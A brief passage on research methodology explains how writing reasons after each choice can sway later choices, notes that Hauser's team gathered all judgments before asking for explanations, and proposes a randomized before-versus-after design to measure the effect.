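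When respondents write their reasons after each choice, the writing can't influence that choice, but it can influence the next one. Hauser's team avoided this by collecting all the judgments before asking for any explanations. To measure how writing reasons affects choices, a researcher could ask a random half of respondents to write theirs before choosing and the other half afterwards, then compare the choices.
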